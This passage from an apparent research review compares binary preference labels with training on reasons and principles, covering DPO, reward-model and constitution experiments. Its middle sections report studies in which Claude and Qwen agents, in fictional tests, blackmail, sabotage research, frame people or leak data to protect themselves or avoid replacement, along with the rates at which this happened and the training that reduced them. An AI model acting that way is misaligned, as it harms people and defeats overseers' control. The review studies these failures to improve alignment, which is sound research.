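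A later stage of Xu and colleagues' training does treat faults differently. Another model scores each answer for task success, safety, helpfulness and the quality of its checks. If the safety score is below a threshold, this part of the reward is only a fifth of that score, however helpful the answer is. Otherwise, it combines all four scores. The categories determine the reward, but the model is again trained on a single number. After all the stages, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score had risen from 53.2 to 86.3 and its helpfulness score from 52.9 to 80.8, but this comparison does not show how much the error types contributed.

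*Learning to Prefer Reliably* (2026) measures each error type separately. It trains judges to assess how well a description captures someone's emotions, using rejected descriptions that each contain one of four planted errors, such as the wrong emotion or the wrong intensity. Adding DPO to SFT on this data raised average accuracy across the four error types from 75.7% to 83.9%, and the score on the original human-labelled pairs from 76.6 to 79.0. The labels were binary, so this is evidence that suitable pairs can teach several distinctions at once. However, the test used the same four error types as training, and these gains don't show what naming the errors would have added.

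### Separating qualities in the model

A category label can also decide which training run a pair belongs to. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, took 6,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness and 6,000 labelled for verbosity. One model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained with DPO on all 12,000 together. For the alternative, Erdogan learned a separate change to the weights from each set and combined them:

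θ = θ₀ + λ₁ τ_helpful + λ₂ τ_verbose

Here θ₀ is the original model, each τ is a learned change, and the user picks λ₁ and λ₂. A linear approximation kept the two changes from interfering. On 100 test prompts, this method achieved better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than the mixed run at any of the learning rates shown. Separate runs with ordinary DPO were less reliable, and some combinations of their changes made the model much less helpful. Labelling the pairs by quality therefore did not guarantee a clean separation.

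Erdogan found that the changes for helpfulness and verbosity were nearly at right angles in most layers. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this doesn't establish the separate features that the third meaning of "learning why" requires. The result also depended on Erdogan separating the pairs first, so it doesn't show that a model trained on the mixture would have kept the two qualities apart.

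A different experiment supplies the qualities but not the reasons. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, predicted which of two Reddit comments would receive more votes. A large Llama model rewrote comments to vary one of 19 attributes at a time, such as politeness, sarcasm or respect for tradition, and small models learned to recognise each attribute from the results. The main model then added their internal representations to its own:

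h = h_text + Σₐ αₐ hₐ

The weights αₐ depend on the text, so sarcasm can count for more in one community than in another. The data has no labels for why a comment won, so the method has to learn the weights from the votes alone. It drops the attribute term increasingly often during training so that the finished model can work without it.

| Attributes supplied | Average accuracy, 45 communities | r/humor |
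|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Nine norms of communication | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Ten cultural values | 84.4% | 88.6% |
| All 19 | 84.9% | 91.4% |

An average gain of 1.2 points is small. The model may already have inferred most of the information in these attributes from the text and the votes, which would favour the second view. Another explanation is that the list omitted the qualities that mattered. None of the 19 attributes is factual accuracy, a gap Li and colleagues mention. The larger gain on r/humor, where communication norms such as humour and sarcasm are clearly relevant, gives some support to this second explanation.

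### Principles drawn from annotators' reasons

Researchers can also collect the reasons first and turn them into general principles. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue that labels alone do not show which principle an annotator followed. In one of their examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two responses politely ask for clarification. The annotator rejected one because its tone seemed dismissive, particularly its request to rephrase the question in English. But the preferred response is also longer and names the words it does not recognise, so a reader who saw only the label might conclude that the annotator values detail. A model trained on the pair could make the same mistake.

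To collect such reasons at scale, the researchers had a language model rewrite annotators' comments as principles, group similar ones, and summarise each group. They then kept the principles that best predicted the annotators' choices. They compared these with principles from an earlier method that infers them from the labels alone. In a survey of 51 people, 80% of those with a preference would personally choose the new principles, and 96% found them better grounded morally.

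But half of the new list's ten principles came from a separate survey, in which people had described how AI should behave in general. The survey may explain most of the preference for the new list, because only 2.5% of the annotators' comments touched on safety, compared with 10.7% of the survey answers, and participants who gave safety, ethics or fairness as a reason all preferred the new list. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, the two methods did about equally well, and on fairness the principles guessed from labels scored higher.

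The same problem affects the models trained on the two lists. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the model trained on the new list made harmful or violent suggestions 11% of the time, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models were nearly identical on general knowledge and social bias. Bell and colleagues would need a third list, drawn only from annotators' comments, to find out what the reasons contributed.

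### Cost and reliability

Binary labels are popular partly because they are cheap to collect, but they are also noisy. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of pairs for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. If every pair has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance that each is right. That makes p about 82% for helpfulness and 92% for harmlessness. At 82% accuracy, a helpfulness label carries only about 0.3 bits of information.

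A label for one of four equally common failure types could carry more information than a binary preference label, even if it were no more accurate. If annotators chose the right type 80% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three, each label would carry almost one bit. The 80% is only an illustration. Agreement on failure types might be much lower, because annotators can often disagree about distinctions such as whether a response is false or merely misleading.

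Asking for reasons may not add much work. Annotators have to compare the responses anyway, and in Peng and colleagues' user study, questions about features did not significantly increase the effort people reported. However, that study was about mushrooms with a few visible properties, and checking whether a journal article exists takes longer than noticing a colour. Short written reasons take the least work to produce. Hong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 write a detailed marking guide for each pair, and these guides were 7.7 times as long as the annotators' comments.

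Collecting reasons does not guarantee that they are useful. Hong and colleagues warn that their method depends on feedback that identifies the deciding criterion, which generic comments do not identify. They also found that about 35% of the HelpSteer3 rows left after initial filtering were exact duplicates. After they removed the duplicates, about 918 of the roughly 1,553 remaining validation examples also appeared in the training data. Unless researchers remove these overlapping examples, tests on HelpSteer3's own validation set will overstate how well a judge generalises.

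Language models can write rationales very cheaply, as Mistral did for Just and colleagues, but these rationales are guesses about why someone made a choice. For the "glooben" pair, a plausible guess would have been detail, when the actual reason was tone. Training on that guess would have reinforced the wrong reason.

Failure types are easiest to label when a program can check the answer. *TOUMAII* (2026) automatically classifies the rejected responses in its 4.5 million preference pairs, in which a model has to call a software tool. The smallest model's failures were mostly missing tool calls, up to 75% in some parts of the data, while larger models more often called a tool with the wrong details. The dataset excludes pairs whose chosen response had a free-text passage of more than 30 words, because checking whether another passage meant the same thing was unreliable. False claims and rudeness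 usually occur in such passages.

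## Training on principles and explanations instead of comparisons

Developers can also supply reasons without attaching one to each pair, by writing down the principles a model should follow and training it on answers or documents that explain them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the closest thing to a large-scale comparison of training on correct behaviour with and without reasons. Its researchers mostly used SFT instead of preference pairs, so their results are only indirect evidence about binary labels.

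### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models: when working as agents in fictional test scenarios, they sometimes acted unethically to protect themselves or their goals. The researchers measured how often a model did this, averaged over three scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

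They traced the fault to a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools as an agent. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but the good behaviour did not carry over when the models acted as agents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down version of the company's training, focused on alignment data, reduced the fault only slightly in a smaller model.

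The researchers sampled Claude's responses to scenarios like those in the test, used another language model to remove the responses in which Claude misbehaved, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. The training worked even less well when the researchers instead selected responses by score from the preference model, which is Anthropic's name for the reward model it uses in RLHF.

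Next they changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding instructions to the prompt during sampling, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. In the resulting responses, Claude more often reasoned about ethics instead of just passing over the unethical option. Training on the best set of responses cut the rate to about 3%.

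In the most efficient dataset, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains that the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests what they should find out first.

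| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, correct actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with more reasoning about values (30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a step that improved the users' questions | 2% |
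| The same advice, without a final rewriting of Claude's answers | 19% |

The advice data performed as well as a dataset 28 times its size and produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic saw a similar contrast in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training close to the test had therefore nearly eliminated blackmail on the test but improved behaviour much less elsewhere.

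### What else changed with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that "the reasons matter more than the actions". The experiments support a weaker claim, because adding reasons also changed other properties of the responses.

The responses in the first dataset already included some reasons. In a sample written without the added instructions, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". In a sample written with them, it lists several ethical obligations and proposes raising its concerns through proper channels. The comparison is therefore between less and more reasoning. The added instructions also asked for particular attitudes, such as transparency and deference to human decisions.

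The datasets also differed in how much a model could learn from each response. The first consisted of Claude's own responses with the bad ones removed. If Claude misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, as it did in the test, a model that perfectly imitated the remaining 78% would make each acceptable response only 1/0.78, or about 1.28, times as likely as before. This is a difference of log₂(1/0.78), or about 0.36 bits per transcript, regardless of the transcript's length. Most of the training would be on text that Claude was already likely to write. Responses written under extra instructions differ more from Claude's usual output, so they could have a larger effect even if explanations had no special value.

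The researchers also report that misalignment fell further when they placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training. The result fits this explanation because the instruction makes good behaviour less expected, so the model has more to learn from seeing it, even though the instruction adds no reason to the response.

The 19% in the last row of the table also doesn't show the effect of explanations alone. In the final step, the researchers asked Claude to rewrite each answer to follow the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Training on the answers before rewriting had left the rate almost unchanged, even though they were produced by adding instructions while sampling, the method that worked so well on the test-like scenarios. But rewriting may have improved the advice, its tone and the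 explanation all at once. To isolate the explanations, the researchers would have needed a version that gave the same advice without saying why.

The quantity of data does not explain the gap, because the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and found similar results. They also chose the best of several added instructions using the same test they report, which probably makes the 3% a little optimistic, but this selection is unlikely to have caused a fall as large as 15% to 3%.

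More varied training data also helped, even without explanations. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chats about harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the task and the users' messages stayed the same, but behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster. Some of what looks like learning a principle may therefore come from training on good behaviour in more kinds of setting.

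### Explanations before demonstrations

In a more controlled set of experiments, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) give the model the reason first and keep the examples of behaviour the same. They add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents discussing a specification, which describes how the model should behave and why. Ordinary SFT on demonstrations follows. The researchers assume that demonstrations don't fully specify the intended lesson, much as preference pairs don't when two faults always occur together.

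In their simplest experiment, the demonstrations are chats in which the model expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A model could infer from these chats that it should favour affordable things, that it should favour American things, or merely that it likes certain cheeses. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

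The two models generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the chats never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held on average over four training runs with different random seeds. Models that trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed the intended values less strongly, so the demonstrations also had an effect.

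As in the example of the citation and the sneer, the training data fitted more than one rule, and the model's starting point determined which one it learned. Documents about affordability may work by making that concept more prominent before the model trains on the ambiguous examples. Li and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so this mechanism is a guess.

They then applied the method to agents that could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, without the test's long sequences of tool use.

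| Share of misaligned actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations in the second row already contained reasons, but adding documents still helped the older model a great deal and the newer one moderately. Models that trained on the documents first did better than those in the second row even when their later demonstrations left out the written reasoning. This makes it less likely that the benefit came only from teaching the models to write out an ethical argument before acting.

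Li and colleagues also report that, with the documents, they needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to match the results of ordinary fine-tuning. That figure doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. The advantage may also disappear with enough demonstrations, since Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without the documents when it was trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning. At least on this test, a large enough set of examples with reasons could apparently replace the separate explanatory documents.

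The comparison in the table does not separate the effect of explaining a rule from that of stating it more fully, because the documents did both. Another experiment comes closer by comparing three specifications built around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained why each rule mattered, and one divided each rule into many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

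Explanations and subrules both reduced misaligned behaviour compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference was in how often a model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this error was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore reduced this error more than extra detail did, but more detailed rules were enough to produce much of the overall improvement in behaviour. The figures come from an analysis of the models' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced their actions.

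Anthropic also found that training its own models on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took several versions of a smaller Claude model, some of which had trained on the documents, and trained them all with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterward, so reinforcement learning did not erase what the models had learned from the documents.

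However, a model can learn a principle as a fact without adopting it. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Models that recalled the constitution better also resorted to blackmail less often, which suggests that the documents affected behavior as well as memory. But a model's accurate answers about a principle are weak evidence that the model follows it.

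Three of the researchers behind *Teaching Claude Why*, including its lead researcher, also co-wrote the work on specifications, and both projects took place within Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The two projects' agreement is therefore less informative than agreement between independent groups. Others can at least repeat the experiments with specifications, because these used open models from Meta and Alibaba and the researchers released their code.

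### Broad improvement from rewards

Results from OpenAI make explanations look less necessary. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They did not first train it on documents explaining those traits.

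One of their examples closely resembles the citation pair. A user writing about a supplement for Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial the model cited earlier is real. The grading criteria include clearly retracting the claim and not inventing citations. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the criteria affect the model through the reward, and the model doesn't learn to write them as an explanation.

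These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was an ordinary mixture. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on the ordinary mixture alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

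When the researchers trained the model only on conversations about health, it still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Few of the preference experiments described here have shown transfer on this scale, and this transfer did not require first teaching the model why deception is wrong.

But the rewards carried more information than preference labels do. A grader with a criterion about invented citations can reward an answer specifically for avoiding them, which the label on the citation pair cannot do. The full dataset also did not exclude explanations entirely, since one of the trained traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking. The experiment shows that a numerical reward can be enough for broad improvement when the grader checks for the right faults, but it does not show that a reward based on overall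 preference would be enough.

Broad improvement also doesn't show that the model learned the traits separately, because it could have become more careful in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a common factor by comparing several OpenAI models' scores across many alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, although a single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation. Different kinds of good behaviour therefore seem to have something in common but not to be a single quality. However, these figures describe differences between finished models, not what one model learned from the added conversations.

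OpenAI has since taken more interest in teaching values directly. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values as well as follow the principles based on them. OpenAI has promised results but has not yet described the methods, so its announcement shows a shared research interest but is not evidence that the methods work.

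### What carries over to preference pairs

Two of Anthropic's findings concern preference training. Its RLHF on chats did not prevent harmful behaviour by agents, and its preference model was a poor guide to which responses to use in the new scenarios. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in those scenarios. If preference training had taught both models a general reason to reject manipulation or sabotage, it would probably have transferred better. But chat data may contain few pairs in which a response was rejected for those faults, so the failure could be due more to missing examples than to any limit of binary labels.

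The weak effect of the 10,000 filtered transcripts is harder to generalize to DPO, because SFT used only the acceptable responses. DPO could have paired each of these with a response in which Claude took the unethical option, and trained directly against that response. This might have reduced misalignment much more. It is unclear whether it would also have improved behaviour in unfamiliar settings, since training a model strongly against particular responses can teach it little about what was wrong with them.

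The ambiguity in the cheese experiment would also arise with preference pairs. Suppose a developer turned the chats into pairs, with the preference for cream cheese chosen and the preference for Brie rejected. The labels would still fit both affordability and attachment to America. Training on these pairs with DPO could not teach the model which explanation the developer had in mind, so the result would again depend on the concepts the model already had. This counts against the idea that a capable model will always work out the intended reason on its own.

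Binary labels would also separate the two values, without written explanations, if the pairs set a cheap foreign cheese against an expensive American one. Li and colleagues deliberately kept their demonstrations ambiguous and did not compare explanations with better-chosen examples. Explanations may be more practical when a principle applies to too many situations for anyone to construct pairs for all of them.

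These experiments also do not show whether a model learns a separate reason for each fault. In the tests, blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime are all ways to protect the agent or its goal, so a general reluctance to take drastic action would reduce all three. The broader assessments cover more kinds of misconduct, but the same reluctance could also improve their overall score.

For some faults, an explanation would address only part of the problem. Documents about why invented sources mislead readers might stop a model from concluding from the citation pair that it should avoid citations altogether. They would not help it recognise that a particular journal article does not exist, so a model that understands why fabrication is wrong can still approve an invented reference that looks real.
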